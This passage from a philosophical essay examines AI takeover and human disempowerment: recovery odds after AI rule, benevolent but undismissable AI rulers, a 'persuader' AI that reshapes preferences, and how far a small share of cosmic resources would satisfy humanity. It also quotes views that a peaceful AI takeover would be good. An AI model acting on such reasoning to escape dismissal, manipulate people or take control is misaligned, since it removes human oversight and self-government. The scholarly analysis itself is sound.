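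Another comparison is with animals under human rule. No other species has ever regained influence over the world by resisting people, but some have regained safety. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling, and several whale populations have since grown. The whales benefited from a change in what people valued, helped by the availability of substitutes for whale oil, rather than from anything they did themselves. They still have no say in how humans use the sea. If this is the better analogy, the most that humanity could expect from moral change is protection, and it would remain disenfranchised.

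Defenders of the argument from history can answer that rulers have often claimed to be naturally superior to the people they ruled. Aristotle wrote that some people were slaves by nature, and defenders of Atlantic slavery said that Africans could not govern themselves. Formerly enslaved people in Haiti disproved this when they defeated France and founded their own state in 1804. But those claims of superiority were false, whereas a superintelligence really would be far more capable than people. The comparison is mainly a reason to check whether a particular AI system has the advantage that people attribute to it.

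A better reply is that people are bad at recognising which regimes will last. Chenoweth points out that observers often describe a government as immovable until a movement topples it, then say it was weak all along. One example is Omar al-Bashir's government in Sudan, which fell in 2019. Western governments made the same mistake about East Timor when they treated its annexation as an accomplished fact. The economist Timur Kuran has explained why such mistakes are common. According to cmarmitage's *How Popular Movements Achieve Regime Change*, people who fear the state hide their opinions, so it appears to have more support than it does. Once enough of them speak up, that apparent support can disappear very quickly.

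This explanation partly carries over to AI. People under AI rule might know even less about what the systems privately wanted than outsiders knew about the citizens of East Germany, so they could not be sure the regime was united. But unlike a dictator, who cannot know what his generals privately think, AI rulers that had tested their enforcers in simulation would seldom be surprised by disloyalty. People would then be right to doubt their judgement of the regime's stability, even if the regime was very stable.

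The list of levers may also be incomplete. Nobody planning a revolt in 1791 would have counted on yellow fever, which killed newly arrived French soldiers at a much higher rate than people who had grown up around it. An AI civilisation might likewise have some weakness that people do not share and cannot now foresee. But unforeseen events can just as easily destroy the weaker side, as when smallpox reached Hispaniola in 1518 and helped destroy what remained of the Taíno population.

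How much this uncertainty matters depends on the threshold for an existential catastrophe. If a recovery would restore everything, a takeover would not count as an existential catastrophe under the looser threshold when the chance of recovery was at least about 49%, or under the stricter one when it was at least about 9%. Uncertainty about hidden weaknesses does not justify assuming a 49% chance, since even resistance to human governments has succeeded only about half the time at best. It is much harder to judge whether the chance is above 9%, because that depends mainly on whether the AI systems would be divided and whether any would care about people.

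## Whether rule by a benevolent AI counts as disempowerment

People will try to end AI rule only if they think they have lost something. Suppose the AI in charge wants what is good for people, is very skilled at achieving it, and treats everyone decently. Most of its subjects might see no reason to end its rule, and it isn't obvious that they would be wrong.

### Four ways for a kind AI to hold power

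Suppose an AI runs the economy, the courts and the settlement of space, acts on human values, and people live better under it than they ever have. It could hold power in several ways. A dismissible AI governs until people vote it out, then hands over its systems and shuts down. A permanent AI governs equally well, but nobody can remove or overrule it. An elected AI also cannot be removed, but humanity gave it permanent power in a fair and well-informed vote. A persuader shapes people's preferences from childhood until they approve of whatever it does, so it never has to overrule anyone.

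The table compares these four by Bales's three kinds of disempowerment and by the value-based definitions of existential catastrophe.

| Ruler | Domination | Incapacitation | Disenfranchisement | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissible AI | None, if people can really use their power to dismiss it | Slight, if people lose skills or purpose | Slight | No |
| Permanent AI | Yes | Slight, if people lose skills or purpose | Yes, unless acting on human values counts as human influence | Only if human control is a very large part of the future's value |
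| Elected AI | Yes, at least for people born after the vote | Slight, if people lose skills or purpose | Humans make one decision, then no more | Only if human control is a very large part of the future's value |
| Persuader | Yes | Serious, if independent judgement is part of a good life | Not strictly, on Bales's definition | Depends on whether the things people come to want are valuable |

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish how much influence people have at a given time from how likely they are to lose it for good. In their view, permanent disempowerment requires both a loss of influence and the lasting absence of any realistic way to restore it. Leaving every important decision to the dismissible AI for centuries would therefore not be enough on its own to disempower people permanently.

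The permanent AI and the elected AI get the same verdict in the last column because they bring about the same future. The vote affects that verdict only if consent is valuable in itself. The persuader is a problem for any theory that measures value by whether people get what they want, since the persuader would score almost perfectly by changing people's desires to match their circumstances.

### Living at a master's discretion

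Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that if computers got control, people would survive only as long as the computers allowed it and, with luck, would be kept as pets. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak has said he would like to be the family pet. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that being kept as a pet would be a disaster even if the AI were kind.

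Sparrow relies on Philip Pettit's neorepublican account of freedom. For Pettit, one party dominates another to the extent that it can arbitrarily interfere in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the more powerful party to follow the other's interests as the other sees them. A democratic government can therefore tax its citizens without dominating them, provided they can contest what it does.

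A friendly AI might interfere with people only when it was good for them. Sparrow replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. The AI might also ask people what they wanted and then carry it out, like a civil service with no policies of its own. Sparrow finds some merit in this, but thinks power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason", meaning that rulers must justify themselves and citizens can stop them if the justification fails. The citizens' last resort is to overthrow the government, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence that chose to resist.

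Sparrow's argument is weaker against an AI that could be relied on never to want to harm people. He admits that this case tests the limits of republican ideas about liberty, but maintains that people would still be at the AI's mercy, because it could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if its design made such a desire impossible. He doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence, or that a machine with the limit would be a genuine agent. Making its motives unchangeable would also make permanent any mistake in its idea of people's interests.

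One practical reason not to count a human ruler's good character as a safeguard is that character is hard to verify and can change. This reason would be weaker for an AI whose goals people had somehow proved to be stable, but the AI and the people it ruled would still be unequal in status. People pass Pettit's "eyeball test" if they can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow thinks people would always have reason to flatter a superintelligence, much as pets work to please their owners.

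In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) replies that Sparrow's argument would apply equally to God. A perfectly good and all-powerful God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could remove God from power. People who accept Sparrow's reasoning should therefore hope that God does not exist, which many of them would find hard to accept. Luck also responds to the point about agency by arguing that a decent person may be unable to want to torture a child for fun but is still an agent.

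Luck thinks people should want the best amount of freedom, not the most. He imagines a future in which people become decadent and fearful, and decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. Luck thinks this future is clearly better if an AI can act against human interests and stops them than if it can never do so and lets them attack. He compares the AI's power over people to parents' power over children, which the philosopher Anca Gheaus defends on the grounds that removing it would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need.

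Luck and Sparrow agree that the AI in Luck's better future dominates people, but they disagree about whether this is bad. Luck's example supports something narrower than general rule by AI, because an AI with only the power to prevent atrocities could have stopped the attack. The comparison with parents is also limited, because parents' power over their children ends when the children grow up. Sparrow allows that people should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets in some circumstances, provided they recognise this as a threat and not a promise.

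### What a vote can and can't settle

People chose the elected AI, unlike the permanent AI. Consent matters in Amy Allen's example of the basketball coach, whose power over the players does not disempower them. But the players can leave the team, while people who vote for an irrevocable ruler cannot later withdraw their consent. Their descendants never have a choice. If ten billion people voted and AI rule then lasted ten million years, only about one in 100,000 of the people affected would have had a vote.

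The power to dismiss an AI may also be worth less than it seems. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government tacitly assume that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. Legislatures can delegate to central banks because they can monitor their performance and take the power back. With a superintelligence, the relationship could reverse, because the AI would understand its supervisors far better than they understood it. The philosopher Joseph Raz has a fairly permissive theory, on which an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do, but even this theory requires that people can judge the authority's record for themselves.

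Rost tests a superintelligence with limited powers against six requirements: legitimacy, accountability, the ability to correct or shut it down, non-domination, limits on its scope, and resilience. The superintelligence fails four of them for structural reasons. Rost thinks better institutions might fix the failures on scope and resilience. The other two would need new political theory, because nobody has explained how a government could justify itself to people who could not follow its reasoning, or how people could avoid domination by something permanently more capable than they are.

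*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes how the power of dismissal might fade without anyone abolishing it. The paper argues that legitimate authority depends on people approving of it conditionally, as members of a community of relative equals. If everyone believed that an adviser was superintelligent, nobody would feel qualified to resist its judgement, and approval would become unconditional. People might also lose some self-respect, which rests partly on seeing themselves as a source of valid claims. The paper supports using AI summaries of public opinion to help a community understand itself, but says that treating them as binding would be "profoundly disempowering".

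In practice, therefore, the dismissible AI differs from the permanent AI only if people keep the knowledge and confidence to dismiss it. It also matters who can dismiss it. *Misalignment or misuse* (2025) warns that AI which reliably pursued human goals could give unparalleled power to the few humans who controlled it. If only a president could switch the AI off, it would be dismissible, but almost everyone else would still be dominated.

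### The problem with the Culture

Iain Banks's Culture novels, a science fiction series, contain the best-known picture of benevolent rule by AI. The Culture has no money and no shortage of anything. Its citizens are healthy and beautiful, and usually live for about 400 years before choosing to die. Superintelligent machines called Minds run its great ships and main population centres.

In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky argues that the Minds are the problem with the Culture, even if they never meddle in anyone's life. He compares them to Aslan, the magical lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories. Four children supposedly save Narnia, but Aslan musters the army and defeats the witch, so the children make no real difference. Yudkowsky expects that people who could have the same wealth, health and freedom without the Minds would prefer to live without them, because people need to make their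 own destiny.

The Culture gives some citizens important work as secret agents in less advanced civilisations. *The Culture novels as a dystopia* dismisses this as a sham, because the Minds could build artificial bodies that did the job better, and concludes that the humans are closer to pets than to independent agents. Yudkowsky similarly argues that small roles a Mind could perform better in an instant do not give people's lives a purpose.

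This complaint is different from Sparrow's. If an AI did everything better than people but they could dismiss it, they could be free in Pettit's sense and still find their efforts pointless. A permanent AI might dominate people without making their efforts pointless, if it kept out of the way and left them real problems to solve. In Bales's terms, the complaint is mainly about incapacitation, since meaningful work is part of a good life for many people.

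Yudkowsky does not oppose all superintelligence. He suggests that people could gradually become as capable as the Minds and then decide what kinds of beings to create. A commenter objected that someone would always become that capable first and overshadow the rest. Another thought human societies needed something like the Minds to protect them from people who want to rule. Both comments suggest that removing the Minds would have more drawbacks than Yudkowsky's question implies, though neither shows that people would be happy to live as the Culture's citizens do.

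### Ruling as physics does

Defenders of benevolent AI could use Bales's definition of disenfranchisement to argue that its rule would not disempower people. If people wrote down what they valued and an AI carried it out faithfully, the AI would do the work but people would set the direction. *Misalignment or misuse* reports the common view that AI with human goals would not disempower humanity, because doing so would conflict with those goals. Whether it would conflict depends on what the goals include. An AI that aimed only to keep people safe and happy could achieve its aim by taking all their decisions away.

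Vladimir Nesov goes further in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, arguing that a superintelligence could shape the whole world and still leave weaker minds to make their own decisions, because leaving them alone could be one of its aims. He compares this to the laws of physics, which people obey in every detail without being coerced. Nesov expects that if humanity survives, it will live under superintelligent government whether or not AI systems seize power. He therefore doesn't count living under such a government as disempowerment, and thinks the important question is how many resources people get.

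The comparison with physics is helpful but incomplete. Physical laws have no aims and don't change, so people can learn them and plan around them forever. But a superintelligence could choose to interfere, and on Pettit's account that option is enough for domination. Nesov's argument is therefore stronger against the claim that people under such a government make no decisions of their own than against the claim that they have a master.

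*Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, an essay from late 2025, asks which decisions are still a person's own in a world where an AI could rewrite anyone's brain. It considers every way the person's life might have gone, excluding histories in which something turned them into somebody else. It then judges whether a decision is legitimate by what the person would decide across the remaining histories. An AI cannot make these decisions for people, because a process that ignores how they would decide is not following their decisions.

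The persuader fails this standard, although everyone approves of it. Its subjects approve because it shaped them to, and most would not have reached the same view in histories where it left them alone. Ordinary teaching also changes what people want, but a good teacher's arguments work better for true conclusions than for false ones. The persuader could have produced the same approval for any policy, so the approval is no evidence that its policies are good.

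A commenter on the essay worried that people who kept deferring to an AI would never develop skills such as impulse control. Even an AI that respected every decision its subjects made could leave them worse at making decisions.

### Doing what people would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed an AI that would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, and were more like the people they wished to be. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision but not his volition, Yudkowsky's word for what Fred would choose if he understood the situation.

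The AI would extrapolate the wishes of humanity as a whole and act only where they agreed. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example that nearly everybody would object to an AI turning them into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that. People would still disagree about pizza toppings, so it should not interfere with those. In Yudkowsky's original version, the AI would need more agreement to steer people towards a particular future than to keep them away from one. He also hoped it would choose a small set of background rules that people could learn, like laws of nature, instead of managing individual lives.

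One of Yudkowsky's stated aims was to keep humankind in charge of its own destiny. Under his scheme, if people's extrapolated wishes were against being ruled this way, the AI would replace itself with something else or shut down. As people became wiser, their actual decisions would come closer to their extrapolated ones, until they could simply vote. He saw it as an advantage that humanity would never hand its future to "an external god", though he thought even that would be better than extinction.

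But until people reached that point, the AI could overrule them. It might override a choice they were about to make if it predicted that their future selves would be horrified by it. Yudkowsky thinks humans should not treat each other this way. If someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, he thinks other people should accept that answer, because humans are bad at predicting what others would want and too fond of interfering. He thinks a reliable AI would need different precautions.

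Extrapolated volition is therefore a better answer to disenfranchisement than to domination. The AI's goals come from people, so human minds influence the future in a way they would not under an AI with its own goals. But Pettit requires that people be able to contest a decision by speaking for themselves, and a prediction of what Fred would say after a thousand years of reflection does not let him object today.

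The proposal's builders also face a difficult choice about how far to trust it. Arbital considers the possibility that most people, even after reflection, would happily keep artificial people as slaves. It suggests using the extrapolated wishes of the AI's builders to approve or reject the result. If the result were rejected, the AI would try again without the parts of people's wishes that showed no concern for others, and would shut down if the second result were rejected too. This might prevent an atrocity, but it gives the builders a veto that nobody else has. Arbital considers the scheme far too difficult for anyone's first attempt at a superintelligence.

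### Keeping the ability to notice mistakes

In an example from Arbital, the ancient Greeks might have told a superintelligence to fill the future with glorious deaths in battle. People today may be making errors that are just as bad. For this reason, Bostrom wants humanity to keep its options open and protect its ability to recognise value and steer towards it. He also wants a future civilisation to have better judgement and coordination and more resources, and to gain these without corrupting its values.

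Bostrom illustrates the danger with a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they might choose a future that seemed best at the time but was dismally flawed. The elected AI resembles this genie if it follows fixed instructions, because a fair vote would not make the instructions wise. A permanent AI that kept investigating what people had reason to value could correct such mistakes. The ability to recognise value and steer towards it would then survive, but the AI would have it instead of the people.

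That may be enough for Bostrom, whose broad sense of "humanity" can include AI. It is riskier if the AI's method of investigating values is faulty, because people would have no way to correct it. The persuader is the most dangerous ruler in this respect, because human objections could be evidence that the AI has misunderstood something, and it removes them without finding out whether they were right.

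A power of dismissal can be worth keeping for this reason even if people often misuse it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that the AI's values are badly wrong, in which case its rule will make the future worthless. People would notice and dismiss it half of the time, saving 5% of the future's expected value. Suppose they would also have a one-in-three chance of wrongly dismissing a good AI, but would then realise their mistake and reinstate it after a delay that loses 1% of the future's value. These mistakes would reduce expected value by only 0.3%, so people should keep the power.

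With the other numbers unchanged, the power to dismiss the AI does more harm than good once the chance that the AI has badly wrong values drops below about 0.7%. It would do more harm if dismissal were hard to reverse, for example because a tyrant or a worse AI took over in the meantime. Yudkowsky considered a much smaller safeguard, a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted future once, before the AI started, and answer yes or no. He worried that such a judge might reject a good future just because it was shocking, as an ancient Greek might have rejected one without glorious deaths in battle.

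### What self-government is worth

In the argument from error, human control matters for its results, so a supporter should accept the permanent AI if it were proven that the AI would get everything right and that people would only hinder it. Sparrow would still object, as would anyone who thinks communities should govern themselves even when someone else could do it better. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for inferring that someone should rule because they know best. Yudkowsky's question about the Culture is a good test of whether people value self-government apart from its results, because he asks whether they would still rather do without the Minds if their quality of life stayed the same.

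Some authors make human control part of the definition of the danger. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) counts highly capable AI systems as an existential risk if their dispositions would systematically increase their autonomy and potential to control people, whether or not they would reduce anyone's wellbeing. The paper argues that an AI flourishing in Aristotle's sense would choose its own projects and resist arbitrary interference, so people would find it hard to dismiss the AI. *Against Agents as an Approach to Aligned Transformative AI*, a quickly written forum post, says that creating even aligned superintelligent agents would probably be a kind of existential catastrophe because autonomy is valuable.

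On the value-based definitions, permanent rule by a benevolent AI would be an existential catastrophe only if autonomy were worth a great deal. Suppose that the results of a future under human control would be worth 60 units, the results of AI rule would be worth 90, and extinction is worth 0. Let S be the value of self-government apart from its results, so that the human-run future is worth 60 + S in total. AI rule is the worse option if S is more than 30. It is an existential catastrophe only if it destroys more than half of the value of the human-run future, which requires S to be more than 120, twice the value of that future's results. On the stricter threshold of 90%, S must be more than 840, which is 14 times the value of those results.

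Someone could therefore reasonably think that benevolent AI rule disempowers people, and that they should refuse it, without thinking it nearly as bad as extinction. A republican might object that good results do not cancel the wrong of domination. That would be a reason to refuse permanent AI rule however well the AI governed, but it would not show that the future had lost most of its value.

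## Whether a small share of cosmic resources is enough

People could govern themselves and live extremely well while AI systems kept almost everything else in the reachable universe. How bad this would be depends on how much people received, whether they could keep it, and what the AI systems did with the rest. These three factors are easy to confuse because "a small share" sounds like a complete description of the outcome.

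### Nesov's argument

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Vladimir Nesov argues that if companies build AGI soon, people will probably end up with a small share of cosmic resources. Nesov thinks AI systems might care about humanity about as much as most people would care about an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which they would not let die out or suffer if they could safely prevent it by giving up very little. AI systems might have this much regard for humanity because they learned from human writing or because attempts to align them partly succeeded. If they can also keep their values from drifting, this regard will last indefinitely.

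A superintelligence that cared even a little about people would care enough to give them excellent lives. Humans make farm animals suffer as a side effect of getting something from them, and they let species die out when saving them would take substantial resources. A technologically mature superintelligence would need nothing from people, so it would have no reason to run a process that hurt them. Looking after them would also take few resources. A superintelligence that already knew how to cure every disease would not have to rediscover the cures for people, and Nesov expects the systems that care for people to use only a fraction of whatever resources people receive. With those resources set aside, the superintelligence might as well look after people as well as possible.

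Matter is different, because even a superintelligence cannot make more of it. Nesov thinks the only limits in the long run are the available matter, the speed of light and the expansion of the universe. He puts the number of reachable galaxies at about four billion, citing a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. Ord's estimate was 20 billion, but the argument works with either figure. Any galaxy that people receive is one the AI systems cannot use for their own purposes, so AI systems that cared only slightly about people would give them a good life but very little territory.

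People might not notice the loss for a long time. Nesov uses "the future of humanity" to mean all the minds that develop out of present civilisation, which may eventually include few or no biological humans. Some of these minds might want to grow until they matched the most powerful AI systems, but a limited amount of matter supports only a limited amount of computation. Long after the stars have burned out, everyone will be living on dwindling reserves, and a civilisation that started with less will have to shrink or end sooner.

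In the comments, Nesov gives rough odds of 2% that humanity gets a significant part of the cosmic endowment, 20% that it goes extinct, and 1% that AI systems warp people's lives against their considered wishes. That leaves about 77% for a comfortable life on a small share.

Nesov concludes that people are in far too much of a hurry to build AGI. At Ord's rate of loss, humanity would lose about 3,000 galaxies, or 0.000015% of the total, by waiting a thousand years, but it could lose nearly all of them by building AGI carelessly. Some people object that humanity might destroy itself in some other way during the wait. Nesov answers that humans themselves would cause almost all the risks on that timescale, and that a humanity able to agree on a lasting pause could probably manage those risks too.

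One commenter called the predicted outcome a very fragile equilibrium, since people would die out if the AI systems valued them slightly less and would share real power if the systems valued them slightly more. Nesov accepts that the argument fails without some minimal regard for people. But the range between extinction and real power-sharing looks wide when measured in stars and galaxies. A trillionth of the reachable resources is about 400 million stars, and a millionth is 4,000 galaxies. The AI systems could give people anything from a trillionth to 1%, a ten-billion-fold range, and people would still have a small share. The balance is more fragile early on, when sparing people might delay something the AI systems wanted urgently.

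Another commenter asked why intelligent beings would keep wanting more, when so many human traditions praise restraint. The reply was that greedy systems would outgrow restrained ones unless the restrained ones coordinated to stop them. A third participant pointed out that the heads of trillion-dollar companies are generally less ruthless than warlords, so the greediest do not always win. If AI systems wanted little, people might get a large share because nobody else claimed it.

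### What one galaxy is worth

If value is linear in resources and the AI systems' share is worth nothing, a humanity left with one galaxy in four billion loses 99.999999975% of what it could have had. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, which uses the larger count of galaxies, similarly concludes that an ideal society filling the whole Milky Way would be worth one 20-billionth of the best feasible future. On this view, the outcome is an existential catastrophe by every proposed threshold.

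Bounded value can give almost the opposite answer. A simple bounded formula is

V(x) = x/(x + k)

Here x is the number of stars people can use, V is the fraction of the maximum value they achieve, and k is the number of stars they need to achieve half the maximum. If k is a million, a galaxy of a hundred billion stars gives 10¹¹/(10¹¹ + 10⁶), or about 99.999% of the maximum, and all other galaxies together could add only the remaining 0.001%.

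The choice of k matters as much as the choice of a bounded view. The table gives the value of several human shares as a percentage of the maximum, again assuming that the AI systems' share is worth nothing.

| What people receive | Linear value | Bounded, k = a million stars | Bounded, k = a million galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun alone | Practically 0% | 0.0001% | Practically 0% |
| One galaxy | 0.000000025% | 99.999% | 0.0001% |
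| 1% of galaxies | 1% | Over 99.999% | 98% |
| 10% of galaxies | 10% | Over 99.999% | 99.8% |
| 50% of galaxies | 50% | Over 99.999% | 99.95% |

People who kept only the Solar System would lose nearly everything in all three columns. Their share would be close to ideal only if k were much less than one star.

Many people's intuitions put k that low. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" that would fit around one star. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Science advances safely, bargaining has replaced war, the Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and artificial minds hardly suffer. The paper calls it intuitive that no future could be good enough to justify giving up a guarantee of this utopia for a 0.1% chance of that better future and a 99.9% chance of extinction.

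Anyone who accepts linear value has to take gambles like that. If people could choose between a guaranteed galaxy and a one-in-a-million chance of all four billion, with extinction otherwise, the gamble would yield 4,000 galaxies on average. On the bounded view with k at a million stars, they should refuse unless the chance of success were above 99.999%.

This is a strong intuition in favour of bounded value, but Forethought gives a reason to distrust it. People tend to imagine that the next thing they want would satisfy them almost perfectly, but when they get it, they notice how much better life could be. The inhabitants of a common-sense utopia might likewise come to see their world as far short of the best.

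### Where bounded value runs into trouble

According to *Beyond Existential Risk*, survival would lead almost automatically to a near-best future only if the bound fell within a fairly narrow range. If the bound were too high, most futures would fall far below it, as one galaxy does in the right-hand column of the table. If it were too low, the present world would already be close to it, and there would be little reason to care so much about the long-term future.

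It is also unclear what the bound should apply to. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, then how much good people can do today depends on how well ancient societies and distant aliens have lived, which seems absurd. The view may then be linear in practice. Suppose aliens already make good use of 10²⁴ stars, 2,500 times as many as humanity could ever reach. Value would be so close to its ceiling that the curve is almost straight over the range humanity can affect. With the same formula, adding one human galaxy would achieve about 0.000000025% of what adding all four billion would, as on the linear view.

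A defender could apply the bound only to the difference that humanity makes. This excludes aliens from the sum, but Forethought objects that it conflicts with a basic principle of rational choice. A person who held this view might reject an option that gave the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value.

The objection most relevant to a small human share concerns suffering. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes an "infernotopia" that uses all of the Solar System's resources to keep a huge number of beings in excruciating pain for very long lives. Making a utopia ten times bigger may make it far less than ten times better, but making the infernotopia ten times bigger does seem to make it about ten times worse. If so, there is a limit to how good an outcome can be but not to how bad it can be.

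People's galaxy could then contain nearly all the good possible in the universe without making up for suffering elsewhere. Forethought shows that even if badness also has a limit, a relatively small amount of suffering could greatly reduce the future's total value. Suppose that goods and bads count separately and symmetrically, and that a utopia around one star would achieve at least half of the maximum possible good. Equally intense misery in just one of the roughly 10²² star systems within reach would then produce at least half of the maximum possible bad, so the future as a whole would achieve less than half of the possible value.

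The alternative is to subtract the bads from the goods before applying the bound. A few bad star systems then matter much less, but this method gives strange results in other cases. If flourishing elsewhere exactly balanced a million galaxies of suffering, adding one utopian star system would turn a universe no better than extinction into one that is mostly great. Under the more natural method, which bounds goods and bads separately, bounded value makes a small human share tolerable only if AI systems create almost no suffering with the rest.

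Somebody who is unsure which view is right could average the values they give. In one of Forethought's examples, common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 of the best feasible future on a linear view and 0.8 on each of two bounded views. If the three views are equally likely, the average is 0.533, so a small share would preserve more than half of the value. This method assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best future is the same on every view. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, that discovery should have cut the linear view's weight by a factor of a billion, which Forethought considers absurd. The methods it finds more plausible give the linear view more weight, which makes a small share look worse.

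### Shares between one galaxy and everything

Bostrom acknowledged that his concept of existential risk is most useful if futures are either very good or nearly worthless. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that dividing resources would allow futures between these extremes. Different groups might settle different parts of space, roughly in proportion to their power at the time. If some used their territory very well and others wasted theirs, the future could have anywhere from almost none to almost all of its possible value.

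A commenter on *Against Maxipok* thought that if resources were divided among a vast number of independent groups, the good and bad territories would average out to about the same total value in most futures, so the main thing would be to survive until the division. That is plausible for a million groups whose values vary independently, but a split between humanity and AI systems has only two sides, and the total could fall anywhere between what it would be if humanity held everything and what it would be if AI systems did.

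If value is proportional to resources, AI systems have no value, and the future would otherwise have been worth 100, then human shares of 1%, 10% and 50% mean losses of 99, 90 and 50. The 1% share is an existential catastrophe at both of Greaves's thresholds. The 10% share falls exactly on the stricter threshold and the 50% share exactly on the looser one, so losing one more galaxy would change how either is classified. Increasing humanity's share from 1% to 5% would make the future five times better but still count as an existential catastrophe, so people who cared only about avoiding existential catastrophe would have no reason to ask for the extra 4 percentage points.

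*Beyond Existential Risk* has a formula that separates the two kinds of improvement. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if people do avoid it, and let P′ and K′ be the same quantities after some action. If a catastrophe leaves nothing of value, the action changes expected value by

(P′ − P)K + P′(K′ − K)

The first term is the benefit of making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the benefit of making the other futures better. In the paper's example, a strong world government would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but make civilisation permanently 5% less valuable. If K is 100, the first term is +1 and the second is −5, so the government does more harm than good, even though it minimises existential risk. A treaty that raised humanity's share from 50% to 60% would add nothing to the first term and 10P′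 to the second.

For a pessimist, even a small guaranteed share could raise the expected value of the future. If Nesov's 2% chance of a significant part of the cosmic endowment is treated as a 2% chance of 100 units of value, and every other outcome is worth practically nothing, the future has an expected value of about 2 units. A guaranteed 1% share, worth 1 unit, would halve that, but a guaranteed 10% share, worth 10 units, would multiply it by five and so be an existential eucatastrophe.

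How people use their share could matter more than its size. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) reports that William MacAskill expects the future, if humanity survives, to achieve only 5–10% of its possible value, largely because people may never discover or pursue what is best. A tenth of the galaxies would achieve 10% of that possible value if people used them perfectly, but only 0.5–1% if people used them as well as MacAskill expects. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers the hypothesis that the best use of resources is more than a thousand times as valuable as most others, but takes no position on it. If the hypothesis is true, 1% of the galaxies put to their best use would be worth over ten times as much as all of them put to ordinary use.

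### Whether people could keep their share

Nesov suggests that instead of a galaxy of their own, people might receive computing capacity spread throughout the AI civilisation. The AI systems would keep them harmless, perhaps by denying them direct access to the physical world, which he says would not require tampering with anyone's mind. But people could not defend such a share, and would keep it only as long as the AI systems allowed.

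Separate territory might be safer. According to *Beyond Existential Risk*, a star system at technological maturity may be able to hold off a much richer attacker, because targets are hard to hit from light years away and defenders can surround themselves with dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wants. This would protect people only if they had technologically mature weapons and AI systems loyal to them, which disempowered people would probably lack.

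Disempowered humans would also find it hard to rely on the law. *On Owning Galaxies* criticises investors who expect their shares in AI companies to become claims on galaxies. Its examples include the Aztecs, whose wealth did not stop the Spanish from taking their gold. Even an AI that respected contracts could probably talk people into signing everything away. And AI systems that found it useful to respect one another's property would have no obvious reason to respect humans' property too.

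Scott Alexander, whom the essay mentions as a possible example of the view, replied that property might survive if AI systems were aligned in the way companies now attempt. Such systems would follow published rules about serving users and obeying the law, and the people in charge would mostly be rich and have an interest in keeping the existing order. Alexander agrees that nobody would get anything from misaligned AI. His reply therefore gives some hope to people who never lost control of their AI systems, but little to people who depend on a misaligned AI's charity.

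Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes a way to enforce such claims in space. Every spacecraft that left the Solar System would carry a superintelligent guard that stayed more powerful than anyone in the resulting colony. The guard would stop the colonists from seizing other people's territory, building weapons that could destroy the universe, or creating suffering on an astronomical scale. Otherwise it would leave them alone. It would have to act in advance, because news of an invasion might take millions of years to reach anyone who could respond.

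A guard like this could protect a human share from much stronger neighbours, if humans had a say in its design before the spacecraft left. They would still depend entirely on it, and a fault common to all the guards would endanger every colony at once. The people who proposed the guards say they would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that the guards would enforce only their narrow code. They also suggest that the guards could switch themselves off once the expansion of space had carried the galaxies out of one another's reach. Outside attackers could then no longer reach a human galaxy, but any AI systems already inside it could still threaten the humans there.

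Even a large share can be worth much less if people might lose it. Suppose people receive a galaxy that would stay usable for ten trillion years, but AI systems have a 1% chance of taking it back every million years. On average, people would keep it for 100 million years, a hundred-thousandth of the full time. Having its hundred billion stars for that long provides as much as having a million stars for the whole period. If k is a million stars, the galaxy's value falls from 99.999% of the maximum to 50%. Insecurity also matters on the linear view, where a permanent claim to one galaxy in a thousand would be worth far more than a claim to all of them with this risk of loss.

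### Fair division

On a linear view, when the human share is tiny, almost all the value of the future depends on the AI systems. If people hold a fraction s of the galaxies and the AI systems get v times as much value from each galaxy as people would, the total is s + (1 − s)v, which is practically v when s is one in four billion. If v were −0.01, because the AI systems caused slightly more suffering than happiness, people would need almost 1% of the galaxies to bring the total up to zero.

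A very unequal split could suit both sides. *Convergence and Compromise* describes a case in which most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority wants as much wellbeing as possible. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took every other galaxy, each group would get a future close to the best it could imagine. Humans with modest wants could make the same bargain with AI systems whose wants had no limit. The timing matters, because people who still lacked ordinary goods might gladly accept a small share, but once they were rich, their remaining wants might be the kind that only more galaxies could satisfy.

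Some people think a small human share would be fair. In a comment on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Matthew Barnett compares humanity to the aristocracy, which lost influence because of the industrial revolution. Hardly anyone regards this as a tragedy, because individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off and everyone else mattered too. A commenter on *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* distinguishes violent disempowerment from a peaceful AI takeover, in which AI systems gain legal rights and people hire them to run society. The commenter says the peaceful kind would be good.

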